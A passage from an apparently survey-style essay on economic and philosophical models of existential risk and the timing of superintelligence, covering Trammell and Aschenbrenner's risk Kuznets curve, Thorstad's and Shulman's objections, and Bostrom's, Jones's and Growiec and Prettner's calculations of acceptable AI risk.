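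*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development continues at full speed, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.39. In its calculations, a year of safety research multiplies all later hazards by 0.36. If that year came before the dangerous period and was itself safe, the cumulative hazard would fall to 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe to 39 percent. These results depend on judgments about the inputs. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

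### Why richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model gives no reason to expect a safe stage. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, hoping that it will later make it safer looks like wishful thinking. Their second model provides a reason by adding a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the danger, even though it makes the pessimistic assumption that every advance is dangerous in itself.

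The planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest goes on safety, for example through bans on dangerous production methods or spending on pandemic detection. Technology level A sets the most that people could consume, so actual consumption is A multiplied by x. The hazard rate is

δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α (alpha) measures how much more dangerous the world becomes as technology advances, and β (beta) measures how much sacrifices reduce the danger. In the authors' simulation alpha is 1 and beta is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard rate, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology, keeps its old standard of living and spends the entire gain on safety ends up with half its earlier hazard rate.

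That is possible only because beta is larger than alpha. Otherwise, no society could make itself permanently safe without cutting its consumption to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as another way of destroying civilization, so they set the case aside. They also assume that beta is above 1, which means that the first cuts in consumption lower the hazard rate the most. With beta at 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption lowers the hazard rate by 19 percent of its original value, and giving up the second tenth lowers it by another 17 percent of that value.

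At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them, and the future they would be protecting is not yet worth much. The hazard rate therefore rises as technology advances. As people grow richer, survival becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, as in Jones's AI model. Eventually the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. This rise and fall is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution grows as a poor country industrializes and shrinks once its people can afford clean air.

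Aschenbrenner's earlier model had the same structure but a different source of danger. Workers and inventors divided their time between consumption goods and safety goods, and risk came from the amount of consumption goods produced. If danger grew much faster with the size of the economy than safety work could offset, catastrophe was unavoidable. In 2016, Charles Jones had also modelled inventors choosing between ordinary and protective technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contrasts the two models. In Jones's, growth is not harmful, though it competes with safety for inventors. In Aschenbrenner's, larger economies face more danger each year, but faster growth can still be worthwhile because it shortens the dangerous period. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), he described this benefit as a smaller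 "area under the risk curve".

### Why gamma has to exceed 1

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, whether the hazard rate falls fast enough for humanity to survive depends on gamma, the measure of relative risk aversion.

Once the planner is spending on safety, the benefit of consuming 1 percent more must equal the harm from the extra risk. That harm depends on the hazard rate multiplied by the value of humanity's future. If the benefit were larger, the planner would allow more consumption, and if the harm were larger, less.

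When gamma is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so the discounted value of the future is also limited. The benefit of another 1 percent of consumption keeps shrinking as people get richer, and the hazard rate has to shrink at the same pace to keep the balance. With gamma at 2, for instance, each doubling of consumption eventually halves the hazard rate. That is fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving forever.

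When gamma is 1, another 1 percent of consumption is always worth the same, while the value of the future rises linearly. The hazard rate then falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its initial level over equal periods, too slowly to prevent catastrophe. When gamma is below 1, the benefit of consumption grows as fast as the value of the future, and the hazard rate settles at a level above zero. In both cases, catastrophe is eventually certain even though the planner makes the best choices given its preferences.

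Economists' estimates of gamma are mostly above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5. But a high gamma also makes people reluctant to take risks for growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a world in which a powerful AI raises consumption without reducing existential risk, so faster growth raises the hazard rate. In one version, where the added risk has an upper limit, a planner with gamma above 1 accepts very little risk however fast the growth. The two results are compatible because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner also becomes more cautious as wealth grows, and spends more on reducing risk.

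### A simulated time of perils

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows at 2 percent a year and the planner discounts the future at 2 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose the remaining values so that the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around 2049 at a little under 0.2 percent. In this simulation, humanity has about a 65 percent chance, from today onwards, of never destroying itself.

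A survival chance of 65 percent means a cumulative hazard of 0.43. Less than a tenth of that arises before the hazard rate peaks, and the rest comes during its slow decline. With these values, the rate eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year and takes about 170 years to halve. Consumption eventually grows at only 0.8 percent a year, although technology would allow 2 percent, because people devote more and more of what they could produce to safety.

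The paper then calculates the effect of technology jumping ahead by ten years today. Humanity would skip the risk of the next ten years on the old path. That risk is 0.011, slightly more than 10 × 0.1 percent because the hazard rate is rising. Skipping it multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, an increase of about 1.1 percent. From a starting chance of 65 percent, that adds about 0.7 percentage points.

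A more gradual acceleration also helps by leading the planner to tighten safety policy before the growth arrives, because people who expect to be much richer soon have a more valuable future to lose. Permanently higher technology has much the same effect on safety policy as a lower discount rate, so faster growth can achieve some of what philosophers hope to achieve by persuading people to care more about the future.

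The gain of 0.7 points is worth having but small compared with common estimates of the risk from AI, so a ten-year delay could still be justified if it reduced that risk by more than 0.7 points.

Very slow growth is a bigger problem. Suppose technology grew in proportion to some power of time instead of by a fixed percentage each year. With the simulation's values, that power would have to be above five for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. If technology grew linearly, society would get richer without limit but would not become safe fast enough.

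### When the danger lies in the experiment

All these results concern state risk. Jones's 2016 paper included a "Russian roulette" model of transition risk, in which each new technology has some chance of ending the world when it arrives. If ten experiments each carry a 1 percent risk, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving all ten, whether they take a decade or a century. Stopping early does improve the odds, because the later experiments never happen. With gamma above 1, Jones's planner advances to a certain level of technology and then stops for good, since people are by then too well off to accept the risk of another new technology.

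Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize this with an exponent ζ (zeta), which measures how the hazard rate responds to the speed of progress. Without any policy response, the effect of doubling the speed over a fixed stretch of technology is as follows:

| Zeta | Hazard rate per year | Time taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | half | 29% lower |
| 1 (Russian roulette) | twice as high | half | unchanged |
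| 2 | four times as high | half | doubled |

Zeta might exceed 1 if laboratories working at the same time cannot learn from each other's accidents, or be below 1 if a shorter period of research leaves less time for something to leak.

A planner who pays for safety responds to faster and more dangerous progress by spending more, which makes acceleration look better. In the model, once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5 instead of 1. The paper cautions against relying on this result, which assumes that one sacrifice can protect against several experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

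Trammell and Aschenbrenner reached a more qualified conclusion in December 2025. They now write that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", but need not be as high as possible. The reason appears in a passage of 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter that quotes the new version. When simultaneous experiments are riskier than successive ones, faster growth raises transition risk while it lowers state risk. The best rate is then finite, though "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

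A small example shows how such a best rate arises. Suppose society needs 100 years at normal speed to get through a dangerous stretch of technological development. State risk is 0.1 percent a year, transition risk over the whole stretch is 0.05 at normal speed, and zeta is 2.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 80% |
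| Normal | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 1.4 times | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 87% |
| Double | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Four times | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 80% |

Faster growth makes this society safer up to 1.4 times normal speed, but beyond that any further acceleration makes it less safe. Whether the real world is above or below its safest speed depends on how much of its risk is state risk, and nobody has good figures for that.

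### How dangerous is standing still?

A reader of leopold's post compared choosing between slower and faster growth to choosing between walking and running through rain. Running keeps a person drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops hang in the air, the person hits the same number at any speed. The reader suspected that existential risk is more like the hanging drops, and that if growth stopped, the hazard rate would fall sharply because nobody would be inventing new dangers.

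Trammell replied that estimates of risk for the coming century are misleading on this question. Ord puts human-made existential risk at around 20 percent for the century, but Trammell said most of that risk comes from technologies Ord expects later in the century. Supposing the present rate is about 1 percent per century, Trammell guessed that most of it comes from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles, and that halting growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent.

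The reply weakens the case for hurry as well as the case for a halt. A rate of 1 percent per century is a tenth of the rate in the simulation. At the lower rate, a ten-year leap forward would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.1 percentage points, and a society that stood still would last about 10,000 years on average.

A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* describes humanity as standing at the foot of a mountain of risk, and points out that stagnation might be better than crossing if the peak is high enough. In the model, that cannot be right for somebody who cares only about surviving forever, because stagnation is certain to end in catastrophe. But a person who would be content with another 10,000 years might reasonably prefer stagnation if crossing is risky enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge a related problem,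 which is that acceleration can shorten humanity's life expectancy in worlds where catastrophe is certain.

The result about stagnation also assumes that safety stops improving along with everything else, but few people who want AI companies to pause want vaccine research to pause as well. A society that stopped developing dangerous technology but kept dismantling warheads and improving vaccines would match the top row of the fixed-calendar table, where 90 percent of societies survive.

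### Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the hazard rate will fall at all. In a comment on the EA Forum, he asks how anyone who believes that technology drives risk and is advancing rapidly can justify expecting a decline.

In *Summary*, Harris (2023) outlines a model from one of Thorstad's papers in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, the expected value of the future beyond the present danger is only four centuries' worth. Halving the risk for this century adds half a century, and halving it permanently raises the total only to nine. Large efforts to prevent extinction have astronomical value only if the danger soon passes, by which Thorstad means that risk falls below 1 percent per century within 50 centuries and stays there.

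Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting this and finds all of them too weak. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, but nobody has explained precisely how that would make it so safe. The second is that humanity will settle other planets, which would help against asteroids but do little against hostile AI or engineered diseases. He thinks the third, the Kuznets curve, is the best argument, but he has three objections to it. One is that consumption causes risk in Aschenbrenner's original model, whereas the worst real dangers come from technology. For example, the risk of bioterrorism grows with the ability to make biological materials, however much people consume. Another is that more work on safety may not reduce risk, and some of it can backfire, since a technology for deflecting asteroids could also direct one at the Earth. The last is that real governments may not do what is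 optimal.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model meets Thorstad's criticism of the earlier one. The first objection no longer applies, because risk in the newer model depends directly on technology. In the simulation, the hazard rate falls below 1 percent per century roughly 700 years after its peak, well within Thorstad's limit. The second objection remains, as a doubt about whether beta is larger than alpha. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it is, but no historical evidence could establish that this will hold for technologies that do not exist yet.

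Thorstad left out what may be the most popular reason to expect a time of perils, which is that advanced AI could manage all the other risks. In his 2022 forum post, he claims only that the arguments not based on AI are too weak. A reader of Harris's outline complained that this omits the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. Another reader, Wei Dai, argued that once humanity has invented nearly everything it can, it will face no more surprises from new technology and can build defences against every known danger. Thorstad also grants that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils is enough to give efforts to prevent extinction astronomical value, but he regards this as one consideration among several.

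### Governments are not one planner

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objects that treating policy as a single global planner's decision assumes away "approximately all of the problem" (a reader quoted his criticism under leopold's post). A planner acting for the whole world would never build nuclear weapons to fight itself. It would have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak, and it would spend far more on making AI safe. Real countries compete, and a country with 5 percent of the world's people bears the full burden of its own restraint but gets only about 5 percent of the benefit. A government that fears conquest may keep building dangerous weapons no matter how rich its citizens become.

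The model's formulas suggest that if the planner in the simulation gave the loss of humanity's future only a twentieth of its proper weight, the turning point would come about a century later. The hazard rate would peak at around 1.5 percent a year, and the chance of surviving forever would fall from 65 percent to a few percent. Acceleration would still lower cumulative risk, because society would still become safer as it got richer. Shulman's objection therefore damages the model's optimistic estimate of survival more than its conclusion that faster growth lowers risk.

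The conclusion about speed is also weaker if competition gets worse as countries grow, or if better policy depends on slow diplomacy instead of wealth. The second possibility is the same as the earlier fixed-calendar counterexample. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, as one of three caveats in their conclusion, that their policy results assume optimal policy and that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration. They maintain that slower growth would lower cumulative risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of wealth. Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom they cite, argue that existing policy is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates.

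Another difficulty is that the benefits of wealth in the simulation build up over centuries. If AI settles humanity's fate within a few decades, as several readers of Aschenbrenner's first draft expected, people will face the most dangerous transition before they are rich enough to become as cautious as the planner. Very fast growth could make them rich sooner, but if AI itself produced that growth, the danger would arrive at the same time. The paper also includes the caveat that acceleration has an ambiguous effect on risks that come from developing a technology.

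### Effective accelerationism and regulation

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose movement that began on social media in 2022. Its supporters want technology, and AI in particular, to advance as quickly as possible. They point out that growth has lifted billions of people out of poverty and that past predictions of technological doom have mostly been wrong. They also think that markets correct mistakes faster than planners do, and that any authority strong enough to stop AI would be a greater danger than AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which argues that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented. He named the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposes.

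Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work gives this view some support by showing that someone who cares only about long-run survival can have reason to want faster progress, and that a permanent halt could be fatal. Pro-growth writers quickly adopted it. *AI acceleration*, in Faster, please!, compares progress to a ladder with dangerous rungs, and says that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces exposure to risk. This is correct if each rung is dangerous to stand on, but climbing faster does not reduce the danger if it comes from stepping from one rung to the next, as it may when a company trains a more powerful AI.

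2PM goes further and tells business leaders that risk "is outrun", which misdescribes the model with policy. In that model, technology on its own makes the world steadily more dangerous, and the hazard rate falls only because society gives up more and more consumption to reduce it. If the planner in the simulation never did so, the hazard rate would grow by 2 percent a year from its present 0.1 percent. Humanity would then have about a 73 percent chance of surviving the next century, a 7 percent chance of surviving the next two, and no chance of surviving forever, and faster growth would only bring the catastrophe sooner.

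The paper also does not argue against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit it finds in growth comes from reaching strict regulation sooner. It mentions that some might read Andreessen's manifesto as opposing such restrictions altogether, and states that its own analysis offers no reasons for that position. But it does not favor broad slowdowns, and supports safety measures today only if they are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. A ban on one especially dangerous virology experiment could therefore be acceptable, but a freeze on biology would not.

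## The case for speed for the sake of people now alive

The economic case for growth concerns humanity's survival over centuries and depends little on what happens to people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well people alive today will live. Under most of his assumptions, they should not wait long, even if there is a substantial chance that it will kill them all.

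### The patient and the operation

Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does. He thinks ageing puts us all in the position of a patient with severe heart disease, and he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation. The patient can expect only several more months without the operation, and many healthier years if it succeeds, so refusing it is not safe in the way that refusing to play Russian roulette is. Whether to have the operation, and when, depends partly on how dangerous it is and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

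His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as

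(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below 97 percent. If ageing proved hard to cure and life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be two thirds.

The 97 percent figure is easy to misread as a recommendation. At that level of risk, a person has a 97 percent chance of dying at once and a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years, for an average of 42 years. Very few people would trade an ordinary life for those odds. The comparison also leaves out the possibility of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

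### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model adds that possibility. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, so a 10 percent fall takes a risk of 50 percent to 45, not to 40. Meanwhile 2.5 percent of people die each year of ordinary causes. The best moment to launch comes when another year of research would no longer save more years of life than the ordinary deaths would cost. His formula gives these delays:

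| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is fast, most of the danger is soon gone, and if it is slow, people die waiting for very little added safety. The longest delays are warranted when progress falls between these extremes. Never launching is best only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research achieves practically nothing.

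Even at the best time to launch, the remaining risk can still be alarming. If the chance of killing everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time is after 8.8 years, when the chance is still 32 percent. Waiting until then gives an average life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

With an initial risk of 50 percent and 10 percent progress a year, replacing the figure of 1,400 years with a million years shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, while replacing it with 60 years lengthens the wait to 19.5. The argument for haste therefore depends on a cure for ageing, but very little on how many centuries the cure adds.

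### Discounting, better lives and caution

When Bostrom adds discounting at 3 percent a year to the same case, the wait lengthens from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The extra centuries of life are mostly far away, so they lose most of their value, while the decades that people could lose in a catastrophe are close and keep more of theirs.

Superintelligence might also make life better. If life after the launch is twice as good, the wait is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it. Discounting shortens the wait here because impatient people dislike waiting for an improvement. If life becomes ten times as good, the wait falls to 4.1 years, but no improvement, however large, brings it below 3.6. When the improvement is large enough, people mainly want the best chance of living to enjoy it, and some waiting improves that chance.

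People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom models this with a gamma of 0.26, taken from studies in health economics. This gamma applies to years of life, so it is not comparable with the 1.5 that economists use for consumption. Doubling a person's remaining lifespan then makes it worth 1.67 times as much to them, rather than twice as much, and they would risk their life for the doubling only if the chance of success were at least 60 percent. If life becomes twice as good, this caution lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to a little over eight.

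That is a small change, but the estimate of gamma comes from research on ordinary lifespans, and nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400. Some people hold that a life is more or less complete at about seventy, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. He accepts that on this view superintelligence should come significantly later, since the young would risk a normal lifespan for extra years of little value. He rejects the view because he thinks long lives seem unattractive mainly when people imagine spending them ill and lonely. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but we can infer little from it about the value of a ninth century of life.

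### Developing quickly and pausing before deployment

Safety research probably will not progress at a constant rate. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and general theory. Once they have one, they can examine it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months after that, then fast progress for about another year. As the easier problems run out, he expects progress to return to its earlier pace for several years and eventually become very slow.

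Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, and six months of further work would reduce it to 10 percent, after which it would fall by only a twentieth each year. Just over 1 percent of the population would die during the six months' wait, and the risk would fall by 10 percentage points. If the wait lasted another year, a further 2.5 percent would die and the risk would fall by half a point. In this example, people should pause for six months and then launch.

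In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. Speeding up the work before the pause can also be worthwhile, because a month of safety research achieves more once the system exists. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on a burst of safety progress once the system exists, which he assumes and cannot yet measure. It also depends on the system being harmless while researchers study it, since in his model a catastrophe can happen only at launch.

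Another version of the model treats the system's initial risk as uncertain. It might be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely, so the average is 50 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. Ignoring the safety work done before the test, one pass would lower the estimated risk from 50 percent to about 20, and one failure would raise it to about 80.

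With tests like these, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date. The tests are crude, since a system with a 10 percent risk and one with a 20 percent risk will both usually pass. Bostrom notes that they are also useless unless the people in charge are willing to change their plans when the results are bad.

The old, the sick and the poor may have a different interest in timing from everyone else, because they have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer an earlier date. But if decision-makers are always healthy and comfortable, each generation of them may find a reason to wait a little longer.

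### How the moral view decides the answer

A much simpler model shows why people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about the date. Let p be the risk that the launch ends in catastrophe, let r be the rate at which safety research reduces p, and let h be the background hazard, meaning the chance per year that people will not survive until the launch. If they wait t years, their chance of coming through is

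e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

Another year of waiting removes about r × p from the risk and costs about h × (1 − p) in people or worlds that do not last the year. The chance is highest when the two are equal, which happens when

p = h / (h + r)

Suppose p is 20 percent today and falls at a rate r of 10 percent a year. People who care about humanity's survival should use the background hazard of existential catastrophe, say 0.1 percent a year, and wait until p has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, which takes 30 years. People who care only about those now alive should use ordinary mortality, 2.5 percent a year, and launch when p is 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent, which it already is.

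| | Launch now | Launch in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 80% | 96% |
| Chance that an average person alive today survives | 80% | 47% |

The assumptions about AI are the same in both rows, so with these numbers the two sides disagree only about whose survival counts. More research on AI risk could still bring them closer, for example by showing that p is tiny.

Bostrom credits Binder with a minimalist timing model of this kind from 2021, which weighed the risk of extinction while waiting against the one-off risk from superintelligence, p. Binder also considered decision-makers who put their own survival first. A government that sees a 1 percent annual chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch once p fell to 9 percent, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until p reached 1 percent. Binder drew the uncomfortable conclusion that publishing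 a safety technique could increase the danger. If the technique cut p from 15 percent to 8, the government would launch immediately. This is harmful only if something would have stopped or delayed the government in the meantime, because otherwise it would have launched a few years later anyway, at 9 percent.

The simple formula gives no value to the years people live before the launch, though in Bostrom's fuller model these add less than four months to the wait in this example. It also assumes that a successful launch ends all danger and that everyone has the same chance of dying each year. In fact, a sick person with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would accept a 50 percent risk at launch, while a healthy teenager can expect to live for decades. The formula also omits outcomes worse than death, such as an AI enslaving people.

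The most important omission is discounting. If life after the launch would be vastly better than life before it, a discount rate acts just like extra background hazard. At 3 percent a year, someone who counts all future people would accept a launch risk of up to 0.031/0.131, or 24 percent, and so would also launch at once. The 30-year wait is therefore justified only if we count future people and don't discount their lives heavily.

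### How much risk Jones would accept

Economists usually ask how much existential risk people should accept in exchange for wealth. In the simple version of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones found that the acceptable risk falls from 33 percent to 2 percent as gamma rises from 1 to 3. Gamma measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Poorer people should accept more risk, because extra consumption matters more to them. With gamma at 2, the average American should refuse to run the AI at a risk of 2 percent a year, but someone who consumes half as much should run it.

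The paper's richer model has a single risk of extinction when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and life expectancy either stays at 100 or doubles to 200. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking in each case:

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
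|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth little more than fast growth, but a longer life is worth a great deal, because the years gained can be weighed directly against the years a catastrophe would take away. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on medicine. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not long-lived should be far more cautious than Bostrom is.

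Jones also tried discounting the future much less, and found that with longer lives and infinite consumption the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent for all three values of gamma. The model only compares adopting the AI now with never adopting it, so this result by itself doesn't give people with an impersonal view a reason for haste, even though most of those who would enjoy the longer lives are not yet born. Those future people could have the same long lives if society adopted the AI thirty years later at a lower risk, and they would lose nothing from the delay.

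Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research and delay. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, reported that some pauses are worthwhile. Another limitation is that Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, and that treating it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

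In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year.

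That is the most society should pay to remove the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. Jones models this and finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. The person-affecting view can therefore recommend both much more safety work and an early launch. These are compatible because faster safety progress often shortens the best delay and lowers the risk at launch.

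### Why Growiec and Prettner accept so much less

Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious results in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year and an AI that takes over the economy and makes it grow by 30 percent a year, but may kill everyone immediately. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts the following:

| Gamma | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, earliest acceptable date |
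|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years after the takeover |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner regard a gamma of 1.5 as realistic. Even with a gamma of 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that current spending on AI safety is far too low.

The AI in these calculations doesn't lengthen anyone's life, which explains some of the difference from Bostrom. But 0.28 percent is also far lower than Jones's results without longer lives, mainly because Growiec and Prettner assume life is already so good. In their model, life at a minimum level of consumption is worth no more than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With gamma at 1.5, people already have 99.5 percent of the greatest welfare that any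 amount of wealth could bring, so further growth can add very little and justifies almost no risk.

Under the same assumptions, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses a figure of six, based on what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. If Growiec and Prettner's planner used Jones's figure, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their claim that society should develop such an AI only if it is almost completely safe therefore depends on the higher figure. Their warning about safety spending does not, since Jones reaches a milder version of it with his own figure.

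### The neglect of future people

The most common complaint about Bostrom's paper is that its moral assumption settles the answer in advance. If only existing people count, and only superintelligence can save them from ageing, then of course they should gamble on it. Some readers thought this no better than analysing what someone should do if they don't mind killing others to stay alive.

Bostrom replied that the paper's title mentions existing people, and that working out what a moral view implies is normal practice in philosophy. He had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier work such as "Astronomical Waste". He also argued that governments act more as if they aim to benefit their present citizens than as if they weigh the interests of everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that existing people themselves care about the future, and that governments plan far ahead for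 nuclear waste and climate change.

A little concern for the future is enough to change the advice. In the case where people launch after 8.8 years at a 32 percent risk of extinction, suppose they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. They could then wait almost 22 years, by which time the risk would have halved to 16 percent, and still expect to live nearly 700 years on average. The recommendation to hurry is therefore much less secure than the 97 percent figure makes it seem.

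### Killing 97 percent so that 3 percent can live

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader took this literally and imagined a technology that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy would be the same as in a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Most people would find the technology monstrous, yet the gamble seems even worse, because the technology would at least leave survivors who can have children.

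Bostrom answered that the simple calculation shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. The offer also produces a very unequal outcome, with a few people living for centuries and the rest dead, which some people would object to even if everyone had started with the same chance.

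These replies explain why someone might reject the offer without rejecting every gamble. They do not fully answer the reader's point that the later models also support launching at high risks, such as the 32 percent above. The distinction between killing and allowing death is also weaker for a company that builds and launches the system than for a government that fails to stop it. The comparison shows that a rise in average life expectancy cannot by itself justify a launch, and Bostrom agrees.

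### Longer lives without superintelligence

People might defeat ageing in some other way. Several readers complained that Bostrom gives no probability for a breakthrough in ordinary biotechnology over the next few decades, and that he ignores cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

According to Bostrom's paper, if a breakthrough made people confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, postponing superintelligence for 50 years would harm them less than a ten-year delay would under present conditions. In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. But he observed that progress against ageing has been slow, and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics although it may already work. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence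 might speed up the medical research, which he saw as a reason to put any pause as late as possible.

This objection affects the best launch date much more than the choice between launching and never launching. Suppose ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200. The break-even risk would fall only from 97 percent to 86 percent. But with an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay in Bostrom's undiscounted model would rise from about eight months to 16 years. Discounting would reduce the effect, as it does in his tables. Even so, anyone who wants to help people now alive has a strong reason to fund research on ageing, which could save many of the same lives without endangering everyone.

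### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström calls Bostrom's choice to consider only existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing towards superintelligence and then, if anyone objects, say he was only exploring a point of view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first, particularly when there may be no time for the rest. He is frightened that policymakers might act on Bostrom's paper.

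Häggström also doubts that the calculations reflect what people want. He expects that an average person would accept less than a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom suggests that people's feelings for others roughly cancel out, since the old want to protect their grandchildren and the young want to save their grandparents. Häggström replies that this covers only relatives who are already alive. Neither has survey evidence, but the burden of proof is heavier for Bostrom's side, because an early launch would impose the gamble on everyone who would have refused it.

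Häggström also objects that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good, but this does not answer the objection about consent. A vote would not remove the conflict between age groups, since a healthy majority could choose a delay that many of the old and sick would not survive.

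## Changing the order of technologies instead of their overall speed

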